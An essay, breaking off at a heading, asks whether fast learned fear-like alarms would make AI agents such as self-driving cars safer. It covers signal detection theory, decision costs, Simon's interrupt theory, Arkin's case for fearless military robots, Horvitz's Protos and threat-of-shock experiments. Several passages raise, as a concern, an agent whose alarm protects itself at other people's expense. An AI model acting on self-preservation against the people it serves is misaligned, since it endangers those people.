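# Whether fast affect-like heuristics would make AI agents safer or more dangerous in time-critical decisions

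## What affect-like heuristics are and what the question asks

An affect-like heuristic is a learned shortcut that lets an AI agent quickly rate a situation as good, bad or threatening and change its behavior before slower reasoning has finished. The idea comes from psychology, where "affect" means a quick evaluation of this kind, usually one that a person feels, such as fear. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, an approaching driver often brakes before thinking clearly about the pedestrian's speed or the distance left. Engineers could build a similar signal into a self-driving car's software, and training might also produce one that nobody planned. Such a signal might make the car safer when it has only seconds to act, but it might also build in habitual reactions that nobody has examined.

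In the truck example, the signal could direct more of the software's processing to the gap beside the truck and less to the road signs. It could lower the evidence needed to detect a person, so that a single shoe below the bumper is enough. It could make the car drop its current task, such as a lane change before a turn. It could also favor one action, probably hard braking, over swerving or sounding the horn. Any of these changes may be a mistake. Software that concentrates on the gap may overlook a cyclist on the other side, and hard braking is a poor first choice when another truck is close behind.

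*Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2000) argues that people undergo all four changes. Its example is someone alone at night who may have a stalker. Creaks and rustles become easier to hear. The person needs less evidence before responding as if to a threat, which catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms. Hunger and worries about tomorrow recede, and the person becomes readier to hide, run, fight or freeze. This is a theory of what emotions are for, not an experiment, and Cosmides and Tooby present fear as a bet. Natural selection tuned it to average results across ancestral situations, so it can fail in any single case, and its triggers may no longer signal danger in the modern world. A machine's learned alarm would be a similar bet, tuned to its training data instead of ancestral situations.

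### Affect and the affect heuristic

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the specific quality of goodness or badness that a thing has for someone, whether or not the person is conscious of feeling it. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (Anderson, Carleton and colleagues, 2019) describes affect along two dimensions, how pleasant or unpleasant a state is and how activated the person is. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, so they score alike on these dimensions, but they are distinct emotions with different causes and consequences. A mood is more diffuse than an emotion, lasts longer and need not have a single cause.

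The affect heuristic is judging risks and benefits by how one feels about something instead of by weighing the evidence. Slovic and colleagues propose that people carry mental images of objects and events, each tagged with positive or negative feeling, and consult these tags when making choices. This is easier than listing pros and cons or searching memory for similar cases, especially when the judgement is complicated or attention is limited.

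Affect is useful in large part because it comes before a decision. Slovic and colleagues describe a gambling experiment by the neurologist Antonio Damasio, in which people drew cards from four decks. Most learned to avoid the decks that combined large payoffs with occasional catastrophic losses. Patients with damage to the frontal lobes did not, and lost a great deal of money. Their skin responses were normal after a loss but absent beforehand, while they were considering a dangerous deck.

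The same shortcut also misleads people. In experiments, for example, they rate a gamble as more attractive when it includes a tiny loss. *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research by Lerner, Li and colleagues, calls emotions "sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial drivers of decision making".

One source of harm is affect that has nothing to do with the decision. Psychologists call affect integral when it comes from the thing being judged, and incidental when it carries over from something else. A driver's alarm at the figure beside the truck is integral. If the same driver is still shaken by a near miss ten minutes earlier and brakes hard for a plastic bag, the leftover fear is incidental. Anderson and colleagues cite a classic study in which a newspaper story about a young person's death raised readers' estimates of the likelihood of other misfortunes, such as floods,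 by 74%. A machine could have the equivalent fault if a warning signal stayed high after its cause had gone, or if frightening words in an irrelevant document triggered it. Integral affect can be wrong too, but it at least responds to the thing being judged.

### The same idea in a machine

An evaluation inside a machine counts as an affect-like heuristic only if it is learned, takes little compute, applies across many situations, and changes behaviour before slower reasoning finishes. Several similar things meet only some of these conditions.

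A fixed reflex gives one response to one trigger. For example, a car might brake whenever a sensor reading crosses a limit that an engineer has set, and the limit stays the same until somebody changes it. A learned alarm could respond to a ball rolling out from behind a truck even if no engineer had written a rule about balls. This ability to respond to situations nobody planned for makes learned alarms appealing, but also harder to inspect.

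An ordinary estimate of value is a closer neighbour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, an agent commonly stores a figure for how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, define it in the standard way, which written out is

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

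Here *r*₀, *r*₁, … are the rewards at each step, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. A driving agent can compare Q for braking with Q for swerving and take the action with the higher value. This comparison doesn't resemble fear, because Q only ranks actions within the task.

A number such as Q becomes affect-like when the agent also uses it to change how it decides. Suppose Q falls sharply for every available action, and the software responds by checking its cameras more often, abandoning the lane change and braking on weaker evidence. Moerland and colleagues, who surveyed 52 papers on emotion in learning agents, describe emotion models as tied to quantities like this. Whether a number is affect-like therefore depends more on how the agent uses it than on how the agent computes it.

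Step-by-step reasoning takes longer than either, as is easiest to see in a language-model agent. Such an agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that uses software tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands on a server or directing a robot. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token requires another round of computation. When the model reasons by writing out intermediate steps, the delay grows with the length of what it writes. Faster hardware shortens this delay but does not eliminate it. Suppose an agent produces 100 tokens a second and needs 300 to think through the scene with the truck. In those three seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 42 metres.

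An affect-like heuristic in such an agent would have to use what the network has computed before it writes that text. One candidate is emotion vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers have found to correspond to concepts such as "afraid".

"Affect-like" describes what a signal does, so the agent need not feel anything. Even for people, Cosmides and Tooby treat whether someone consciously feels fear as a separate question from whether their mind has entered the configuration that defines fear, because people often act as if gripped by an emotion while denying that they feel it.

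### Hits, misses and false alarms

A remark that some alarm has made an agent "more cautious" can mean two quite different things, and signal detection theory separates them. The theory applies wherever a decision-maker must tell two kinds of situation apart on imperfect evidence. With danger and safety as the two kinds, an alarm has four possible results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian about to step out | Hit: 93.32% | Miss: 6.68% |
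| Nobody behind the truck | False alarm: 30.85% | Correct rejection: 69.15% |

The percentages come from a worked example in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), with a pedestrian in place of the abstract signal. Each row adds up to 100%, so the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless scenes that set off the alarm. This differs from the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how often pedestrians step out.

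From the hit rate and the false-alarm rate the theory derives two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 93.32% becomes 1.5, and 30.85% becomes −0.5. For the alarm in the table, d′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0, and c is −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5.

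The first measure, d′, is sensitivity: how well the decision-maker tells danger from safety, whatever its readiness to raise the alarm. A value of 0 means that it cannot tell them apart at all. The second, c, is the criterion, which measures how much evidence the decision-maker needs before raising the alarm. At 0 it favours neither answer, and a negative value means a readier alarm. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses the meaning, so figures from different studies need checking before anyone compares them.)

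Suppose an engineer adds a fear signal to this car and the hit rate rises to 97.7%. The signal may have lowered the criterion from −0.5 to −1 and left sensitivity at 2.0, which gives a false-alarm rate of 50%. Or it may have directed the cameras to the right place, raising sensitivity to 3.0 with the criterion unchanged, in which case the false-alarm rate falls to about 16%. The car saves the same share of pedestrians either way, but it sees better only in the second case. A lower criterion can still be worth having, depending on how common danger is and how harmful each kind of mistake is, but an engineer can get one by turning down a threshold, without anything like fear.

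Medicine has a way to use a sensitive alarm without acting on every false one. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists discovered they disagreed partly because their criteria differed, and were then told to go through all their images with a low criterion and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. An AI agent could likewise follow a quick alarm with careful reasoning, but it may not have time to do so in a time-critical decision, where waiting to gather evidence or think raises the expected harm.

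These measures need some care in tests of AI agents. Sensitivity is independent of readiness only if the evidence from dangerous scenes and from safe ones follows normal curves of equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful. Small tests are also a problem because a system that catches 20 of 20 staged emergencies has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The most common fix is to score it as 19.5 out of 20, so the resulting d′ depends partly on how many emergencies the testers staged.

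### Simon's interrupt and Arkin's machines without fear

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made a classic argument for building something like fear into a thinking system. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking, unlike a computer program, is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once.

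Simon began from the premise that a mind can attend to only a few things at a time. It can still serve many goals, for example by queuing them and taking each in turn, and this is good enough in a mild environment. But some goals have deadlines, and a system that always finishes its current task before checking for anything more urgent will eventually come to harm. Simon concluded that it needs an interrupt mechanism. Some processing must run more or less continuously alongside the main task to notice conditions that call for a change, and it must be able to set the main task aside, either permanently or until the emergency is over. On Simon's account, emotion is this mechanism in operation. Sudden events, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety can all trigger it.

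In Simon's account, an interruption can trigger a long, organised course of action as well as a simple startle reflex. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft, for example, may respond with a whole sequence of actions. Learning changes both what interrupts people and how they respond. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while a practised rider seldom needs to. Simon also noted that a persistent, intense stimulus can keep interrupting the response it triggered, preventing organised action, and that a painful failure can make the next response hastier and less suitable. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon in a longer tradition, from John Dewey to later computational theorists, that links emotion to interruptions and conflicts among goals.

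Simon's argument needs some stretching to support affect-like heuristics in AI agents. Simon said that the subject was "the behavior of humans, not the capabilities of computers". A modern machine can run a watching process and a reasoning process side by side, which makes the first requirement easy to meet. The second remains, because the car has only one set of brakes and something has to settle which process controls them. The larger gap is that a fixed collision alarm satisfies both requirements. The argument shows why an agent with deadlines needs an interrupt, but whether that interrupt should be learned and general, as fear is, depends on how well such an interrupt performs.

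Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, saw the absence of fear as an advantage. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that autonomous military robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He acknowledges funding from the US Army Research Office in a later essay. Arkin gives six reasons, three of which concern affect. A robot doesn't need a drive for self-preservation, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure whether someone is a combatant, even at the risk of being destroyed. It can be built without emotions that cloud judgement, such as fear. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe and ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin cites this as a suspected factor in the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in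 1988. His other three reasons are better sensors, faster combination of information, and the ability to monitor and report misconduct on all sides.

Arkin's evidence about emotion does not fully support the conclusion. It includes a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq, roughly 10% of whom said they had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property needlessly. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. These data are self-reported and concern anger. For fear, Arkin quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer but gives no measurement of its effect on conduct. Arkin also does not reject affect in machines altogether. One unsolved problem listed in the paper is how a robot should adjust its own constraints after violating a norm. Arkin expects this to involve "reflective and affective processing"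 and cites his earlier work on an "ethical adaptor" derived from moral emotions.

The two positions conflict only in part. The alarm in the truck example protects a pedestrian, and a car could have it without any concern for its own survival. Arkin's first point is therefore an objection only to alarms about the agent's own survival. The point about scenario fulfilment is a more fundamental objection, because a signal that narrows attention and lowers the criterion could lead an agent to settle on "threat" and disregard the information that follows.

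A test could compare two copies of the same agent, one with the learned signal and one without, in the same emergencies under the same deadline. The results would support Simon if the copy with the signal showed higher sensitivity when it had to act, and if it abandoned its emergency response and resumed its task once new evidence showed that the danger was unreal. The learned signal would also have to outperform a fixed alarm to justify its use. The results would favour Arkin if the copy without the signal did as well or better, or if the signal only lowered the criterion, responded to irrelevant cues, or made the agent act sooner to protect itself at other people's expense.

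Arkin's test, that robots should outperform human soldiers in comparable circumstances, cannot show whether fear would help or hurt a robot's decisions, because a robot might pass it by having better sensors. The effect may also depend on the time available, since a signal that improves decisions when an agent has half a second could make them worse when it has a minute.

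## When a quick alarm is worth more than further thought

When an agent suspects danger, acting at once is better than thinking further if protective action has little downside, the harm would be great, and the harm may arrive before more thought could change the decision. Decision theory and signal detection theory provide ways to calculate when this is so, and sometimes an alarm is worth using even though most of its warnings are false.

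### How likely danger must be before acting pays

Suppose that a protective action costs C and averts a harm L, and that the probability of danger is p. An agent that acts pays C whether or not the danger is real. An agent that does nothing loses L with probability p, so its average loss is pL. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means

p > C/L

If a collision does 100 times as much harm as braking, a car should brake whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. Over many such events, this rule gives the lowest average harm. Both harms must be measured on the same scale, so somebody has to decide how much a jolted passenger matters compared with an injured pedestrian.

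*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this rule to explain why the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain and coughing, so often respond when there is no threat. In Nesse's example, someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, while an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories. Fleeing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of these responses will be false alarms but still normal. People similarly put up with frequent small annoyances from a smoke detector to avoid a rare catastrophe.

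The 99% figure is strictly true only for noises right at the threshold. A roar is much more likely than a rustle to come from a lion, so someone who flees from both will be wrong less than 99% of the time. Nesse also notes that better information reduces false alarms without making anyone less safe. The calorie figures are illustrative, so the example shows only that a well-set system can produce frequent false alarms, not that any particular alarm is well set.

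The lion example leaves out time. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts another example from Nesse and colleagues, in which an impala hears a sound behind a bush. The sound is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be definitely a lion. The impala could investigate before deciding, but investigating is slow and therefore risky. An all-or-nothing panic response lets it start preparing for danger before it knows what is there.

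### The best setting for an alarm

A car's sensors supply evidence of danger, such as a dark shape below a bumper, rather than a direct measure of its probability. The likelihood ratio is how often that evidence appears in dangerous scenes divided by how often it appears in safe ones. If the shape appears in 30% of dangerous scenes and 3% of safe ones, its likelihood ratio is 10.

Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, give the standard formula for the best criterion. If π is the base rate, meaning the share of all events that are dangerous, the alarm should sound when the likelihood ratio exceeds

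β* = [(1 − π)/π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The penalty for a miss here is how much worse a miss is than a hit. If a collision is a loss of 100 and braking is a loss of 1, the penalty is 99, because a car that detected the danger would still have braked.

This is the C/L rule in another form. A probability above C/L is the same as odds above C/(L − C), and Bayes' rule gives the odds of danger as the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Dividing by the base-rate odds leaves the formula for β*. To convert the result into the criterion c, which measures how much evidence the alarm needs, Luan and colleagues divide its logarithm by the sensitivity d′:

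c* = ln β*/d′

If 20 of every 1,000 events are dangerous, β* is 49 × 1/99, or about 0.5. For an alarm with a d′ of 3.3, c* is then about −0.2, so the alarm should sound on slightly less evidence than it would at a neutral setting. If only one event in 1,000 is dangerous, β* rises to about 10 and c* to about +0.7. The alarm should then need considerably more evidence to sound, even though a collision is as bad as before. When danger is rare enough, erring on the side of caution is therefore a poor policy unless the evidence is strong.

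A less sensitive alarm has to rely more on costs and base rates because its evidence is poorer. With 20 dangers per 1,000 events and a d′ of 1, c* falls to about −0.7. If d′ were 0, the evidence would be worthless, and the only options would be to brake at every event, for a total cost of 1,000, or never to brake, for a total cost of 2,000.

### A quick alarm against a slow reasoner

This invented example adds the effect of delay. Of 1,000 events, 20 are dangerous. A collision does 100 units of harm and braking does 1. A quick alarm catches 95% of the dangers and brakes needlessly in 5% of the safe events. A slow reasoner would catch 99% and brake needlessly in only 1% of the safe events, but half of the dangers cause a collision before it finishes.

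| | Quick alarm | Slow reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions before a decision | 0 | 10 |
| Collisions after a missed danger | 1 | 0.1 |
| Needed brakes | 19 | 9.9 |
| Unneeded brakes | 49 | 9.8 |
| Total cost if an unneeded brake costs 1 | 168 | about 1,030 |
| Total cost if an unneeded brake costs 50 | about 2,569 | about 1,510 |

With the original penalties, the quick alarm's total penalty is about one-sixth of the slow reasoner's, even though 49 of the alarm's 68 brakes (72%) are unnecessary. Almost all of the slow reasoner's penalty comes from the ten collisions that happen while it is thinking. If it could answer instantly, its total would be only about 50. It would have to be nearly that fast to beat the quick alarm, which does better once more than about 6% of the dangers strike before the slow reasoner finishes.

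If a lorry is following closely, an unneeded brake might cause 50 units of harm. The ranking then reverses, and the slow reasoner causes less total harm despite its ten early collisions. The two designs cause equal total harm when an unneeded brake causes about 23 units.

This reversal happens only if the quick alarm's criterion stays the same. When an unneeded brake carries a penalty of 50, the car should brake only if the chance of danger exceeds about 34%, which raises the quick alarm's best criterion from −0.2 to about +1. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread for safe and dangerous events, the reset alarm catches about 75% of the dangers and brakes needlessly in about 0.4% of the safe events. Its total penalty is then about 733. The slow reasoner does worse with any criterion, because its ten early collisions alone add 1,000. In this example, the high penalty for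 false alarms is a reason to make the quick alarm stricter before giving up its speed.

### How long to think

The slow reasoner in the example always runs to the end, but a better one would stop when further thought was no longer worth the wait. Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford University, studied this problem in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). He imagines a computer in an intensive-care unit that must decide whether to give a costly treatment to a patient with breathing trouble. The longer the computer runs, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition it treats, but even a perfect answer loses value while the patient gasps for breath.

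Let V(t) be the value that an answer reached after t seconds would have if it came without delay, and let D(t), between 0 and 1, be the fraction of that value left after the wait. Horvitz multiplies the two, and the computer should stop when V(t) × D(t) is largest. Further thought is worthwhile only while V grows by a larger percentage each second than D shrinks. After that point the estimate continues to improve, but the delay harms the patient more than the improvement helps.

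The best method of reasoning also depends on urgency. Horvitz compares a simulation that becomes very precise if it has time with a rougher method that considers the most important factors first. The simulation is better when the patient is fairly stable. If the patient begins to show critical signs of poor oxygenation, the rougher method is better because it gives a better early answer. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored default rule can be better than both, even though more computing would never improve it. Horvitz illustrates this with sketched curves, not measurements, so the argument shows that a reflex can be the best choice but not how often it is.

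*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, a working program that decides when to stop computing and act. Before each short step of computation, Protos estimates the expected value of computation, which is the benefit of one more step minus the harm from the extra delay. It acts when this estimate reaches zero. If that happens immediately, Horvitz and Rutledge call the result a "reflex action".

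In one test case, a patient has very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause is either heart failure, which calls for a drug to remove fluid from the body, or low blood volume, which calls for more fluid. The wrong treatment is life-threatening. Protos computed for 115 seconds and recommended treating heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure further, which made the value of the heart failure treatment decay at 0.8% a second instead of 0.1%. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before it had proved this was the better choice. At the faster rate, the treatment keeps about 79% of its value after 30 seconds but about 40% after 115.

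Protos looks only one step ahead, which sometimes causes errors. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases in which it kept computing because each step looked worthwhile, even though its expected result got steadily worse. They also found that small changes in the assumed harm from delay could change the recommended action, and that assuming greater harm sometimes made Protos compute for longer.

### What changes as a deadline approaches

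Many emergencies have a deadline that nobody can predict exactly. The pedestrian behind the truck may step out in one second or in three. Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, prove how much evidence an ideal decision-maker should demand in such a situation. The decision-maker receives observations one at a time and updates the probability that the first of two hypotheses is true. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, a small amount for each further observation, and at least 0.5 for missing the deadline.

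Without a deadline, the best policy is to answer as soon as the probability reaches a fixed upper or lower threshold, such as 95% or 5%. Frazier and Yu show that when there is a deadline, the two thresholds should move towards each other over time and eventually meet.

The reason is easiest to see by working backwards. At the last moment, any answer is at least as good as none, because even a guess has an average loss of only 0.5. One step earlier, another observation is useful only if it might change the answer, so waiting is worthwhile only when the probability is close to 50%. Further back, there is time for several more observations, so even a decision-maker with a firmer opinion may gain by waiting.

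Uncertainty about the deadline makes an early answer more attractive. In simulations with an average deadline of 40 observations, the decision thresholds closed sooner when the deadline was harder to predict. They also closed sooner when the penalty for missing the deadline was larger, but this effect grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the penalty.

An agent that accepts weaker evidence as time runs out may therefore be behaving correctly. But the result doesn't fully justify a fear signal. As time runs out, Frazier and Yu's decision-maker needs less evidence to conclude either that there is danger or that there isn't, whereas fear reduces only the evidence needed to conclude that there is danger. Their model also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a missed danger is much worse than a needless brake, the thresholds should meet near C/L instead of near 50%. In the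 original braking example, a car that has run out of time should brake unless it is at least 99% sure that the road is clear.

The proof also assumes that the longer the deadline has failed to arrive, the more likely it is to arrive soon. This isn't true of some dangers. Suppose the pedestrian will either step out within a second or stand at the kerb for ten minutes waiting for a bus. If the pedestrian doesn't step out in the first second, the car has more time than it estimated, and it may be right to require more evidence again.

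A delay can also make the protective action less effective, so justifying it takes stronger evidence. Horvitz and Rutledge show that as the benefit of a medical treatment decays, the probability of disease needed to justify it rises. The same would apply to a brake. If early braking averts a harm of 100 but itself does a harm of 1, it is justified once the probability of the greater harm exceeds 1%. If late braking averts only 20, that threshold rises to 5%. Shortage of time is a reason to decide sooner, but the right decision may change as time passes.

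### Stored responses and simple cues

One way to make an alarm quick is to work out its answers in advance. *The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 1989) compares a machine that calculates the probability of a hypothesis from all the evidence with one that looks up the best action in a stored table. The table is faster, but it doubles in size with each added yes-or-no cue. In this analysis, when a few cues were strong, about 16 cues were enough to keep the loss below 1%, and a table for 16 cues has 65,536 entries. When most cues were weak, the same performance required about 50 cues, and therefore more than a quadrillion entries.

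These figures come from hypothetical patterns of evidence, but they suggest that stored reflexes work best where a few cues reliably indicate danger. A trained neural network avoids the memory limit, but engineers can no longer look up what the machine will do in each situation.

A fast-and-frugal tree asks a few questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. These trees are easy to inspect and need far less memory than a full table listing a decision for every combination of answers. Luan and colleagues give the example of START, a procedure that paramedics use to sort casualties when there are too many to treat at once. Anyone who can walk can wait for treatment. Among the rest, anyone who takes 30 or more breaths a minute or cannot follow simple commands gets immediate treatment. The paramedic does not have to add up or weigh the answers.

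Luan and colleagues show that the arrangement of a tree's exits corresponds to the criterion in signal detection theory. A tree raises an alarm readily if its early exits all lead to "danger", and less readily if they all lead to "safe". The quality and order of the cues determine d′, which measures how well the tree distinguishes danger from safety. A designer can therefore make a tree more cautious by changing its exits and can see exactly what has changed.

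Simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones, as well as faster. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews tests of take-the-best, a rule for predicting which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The rule checks cues from the most to the least reliable and stops at the first one that distinguishes the two. Across 20 studies, take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better. On the city problem, it also predicted more accurately than a nearest-neighbour method and two programs that build decision trees.

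Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by splitting the average error of a prediction method into parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many possible samples of data. Variance is the error that comes from a method learning different things from different samples. A flexible method usually has low bias, but with only a few noisy examples it fits accidents of the sample as if they were real patterns. A simple rule is less prone to this mistake. Simple rules are therefore most likely to outperform flexible methods when examples are few, the data are noisy, and the cues largely repeat one another. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, the simple rule take-the-best did worse than a version that ordered its cues more carefully.

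Medicine provides some practical support. Luan and colleagues describe a short decision tree for judging which patients with severe chest pain need a coronary care unit. It predicted better overall than a regression using eight cues. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* cites several studies in which such trees diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors or more complex models, especially after training on small sets of cases.

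These results apply only partly to current AI systems. A self-driving car may have learned from so many hours of ordinary traffic that variance is no longer the main problem. A simple cue may still help in emergencies, which are much rarer, unless engineers can simulate enough of them realistically. An affect-like heuristic may also not be simple. A fear signal may be quick to compute but come from a network with millions of parameters, in which case the argument about variance gives no reason to trust it.

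### How the calculation can go wrong

The first danger is that someone sets the losses wrongly. If engineers assign a needless brake a loss of 1 when the true loss is 50, they will choose the quick alarm, whose total loss in the example is 2,569, when a stricter setting would have reduced it to 733. Some losses are hard to estimate. To put a value on delay, Horvitz and Rutledge had Rutledge, an emergency physician, imagine being the patient and state what risk of instant death would be worth taking to be rid of the illness. Protos's values for delay therefore came from one person's answers to hypothetical questions.

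The harm done by a false alarm can also change as alarms accumulate, though the usual calculation treats it as constant. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models how animals respond to the alarms of other species, relaxes this assumption by considering how falling energy reserves affect the decision to flee. A car's fiftieth needless braking may do more harm than its first if it leads the owner to switch the system off.

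A changed environment is harder to correct for, because the alarm may show no sign of a problem. Both the base rate and the likelihood ratios come from past events. If dangers become rarer, an alarm with the old criterion will sound too readily. If dangers take a new form, the alarm's sensitivity will fall, and changing the criterion cannot fully make up for that.

*Human Heuristics for Autonomous Agents* (Bagnoli, Guazzini and Liò, 2008) describes a simulation in which software agents exchanged messages, some of them corrupt. An agent could check a message against a central database, which used resources, or rely on its memory of how trustworthy the sender had been. This memory was the best way to detect corrupt senders when they stayed the same, but it was useless when they changed at every step. An estimate of the overall level of corruption still helped in that case, because agents checked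 more messages when it rose. Agents that forgot past experience faster made fewer errors but needed more checks.

Finally, the protective action may be harmful. The C/L rule assumes that acting removes the danger completely and that C is the same whether or not the danger is real. Neither assumption holds when a car brakes in front of a lorry, and in real emergencies automated vehicles have hurt people by stopping or pulling over at the wrong time. The threshold doubles to 2C/L if an action averts only half of the harm, and no probability of danger can justify an action that does more harm than it averts.

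The patient who may have either heart failure or low blood volume is the hardest version of this problem, because each treatment could kill if the diagnosis is wrong and doing nothing is also dangerous. An alarm that signals only "danger" is little help in choosing between the treatments. A quick alarm is much more useful when a low-risk first step helps in either case. A car, for example, might ease off the accelerator, which loses little time if the road is clear and leaves more time for slower reasoning if it is not.

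## What threat does to human perception and judgement in experiments

In laboratory experiments, people under threat become slightly better at detecting faint, coarse shapes, and they accept bad news on weaker evidence. Threat usually leaves their choices between simple gambles unchanged, but in one experiment it made them slower to learn which options led to losses. Some of these experiments measure sensitivity (how well people tell a signal from noise) separately from the criterion (how much evidence they require), so they help show which of the two fear changes.

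Many of the experiments use the threat of electric shock. Researchers attach electrodes to a volunteer's hand or wrist and find a shock level the volunteer calls unpleasant but not painful. The volunteer then does a task while a signal on the screen shows whether a shock could come. The researchers give few shocks because they want to study people who are expecting harm. Volunteers usually work through both safe and threatening periods, so the researchers can compare the same person in both states.

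### Seeing a faint target

De Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022) tested perception in *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*. They showed 52 people a patch of stripes or random noise for 17 milliseconds, covered it with noise a moment later, and asked them to report whether they had seen stripes. They set the difficulty so that people were right about three-quarters of the time. On half of the trials, the colour of a dot warned that a shock might come.

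Under threat, participants detected 68% of the striped patches, compared with 65% when they were safe. Their sensitivity, d′, rose from 1.55 to 1.66, and their criterion did not change significantly. The published averages imply that the false-alarm rate was about 12% in both conditions. In the truck example, this would correspond to a car with better perception rather than a lower threshold. The improvement is small, but earlier experiments also found improvements. In one that de Voogd and colleagues cite, people judged the angle of stripes more accurately after a glimpse of a fearful face than after a neutral one.

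The experiment also tested whether threat makes people rely more on what they expect to see. Before each main block, participants did a short block without shocks in which the stripes appeared on either 20% or 80% of trials. In the main block, they reported stripes more readily after the frequent stripes (criterion 0.20) than after the rare ones (0.53). Threat did not change this effect. It also did not make people readier to report stripes in general, as a "better safe than sorry" rule would have done.

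Two features of the design may explain why the criterion did not change. Participants had to wait four seconds before answering, so they were never in a hurry. The stripes were also unrelated to the shocks, so fear of a shock gave participants no particular reason to report a harmless pattern that might not be there.

### Freezing before acting

Participants' heart rates fell by an average of 4.4 beats a minute in the threatening trials, compared with 3.0 in the safe trials. A slowing heart is a sign of freezing, which *Freeze for action* (Roelofs, 2017) reviews in animals and people. Animals freeze at intermediate levels of threat, for example when a predator is nearby but not yet attacking. They stay still and their hearts slow, but their muscles remain tense. They fight or flee when an attack is imminent.

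Roelofs describes freezing as a brake on a body that is already prepared to move. When researchers blocked the part of the midbrain that applies this brake in rats, the animals no longer kept still and their hearts did not slow, but their blood pressure and muscle tone still rose. Freezing therefore differs from "playing dead", a limp and unresponsive state that can follow after a predator makes contact, because it interrupts the animal's current action but leaves it able to take another.

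Freezing also seems to change which details people see. Roelofs recounts an experiment by Lojowska and colleagues in which participants judged whether a striped patch was tilted left or right. Under threat of shock, they could detect smaller tilts when the stripes were broad, but got worse when the stripes were fine. Participants whose hearts slowed more improved more on the broad stripes. This trade-off might help someone notice a large shape moving among trees while making it harder to see what a person is holding.

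Threat may therefore have improved sensitivity only to the kind of detail that freezing helps people see, because the stripes de Voogd and colleagues used were even broader than the broad stripes in the tilt experiment. Freezing also may not have caused the improvement. Participants' hearts slowed more on trials with hits than on trials with misses, but this happened in the safe condition too, and ordinary attention could explain it.

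If freezing prepares people to act, it should make their next response faster. Klaassen, Held and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Defensive freezing and its relation to approach–avoidance decision-making under threat* with 42 people who stood on a platform that measured their sway. Each trial paired one to five euros with one to five shocks. Participants who approached a target on the screen had a 40% chance of getting the money and a 40% chance of getting the shocks. Avoiding the target cut each chance to 10%. In some trials they pressed a button to approach and did nothing to avoid, and in others the reverse.

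In this task, people approached more often when the money increased and less often when the shocks did. More shocks also made them more likely to do nothing, whether that meant approaching or avoiding. Participants whose hearts slowed more before a decision, a sign of freezing, responded faster, but the slowing did not directly predict whether they would approach or avoid.

An exploratory analysis suggested a possible drawback. Some participants generally preferred to press the button, and others to do nothing. Those whose hearts slowed most under high threat gave less weight to the money and shocks when approaching required the response they didn't prefer. Klaassen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for later work, since the correlation was modest (0.36), came from 40 people and wasn't corrected for the other correlations they tested.

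### Accepting bad news

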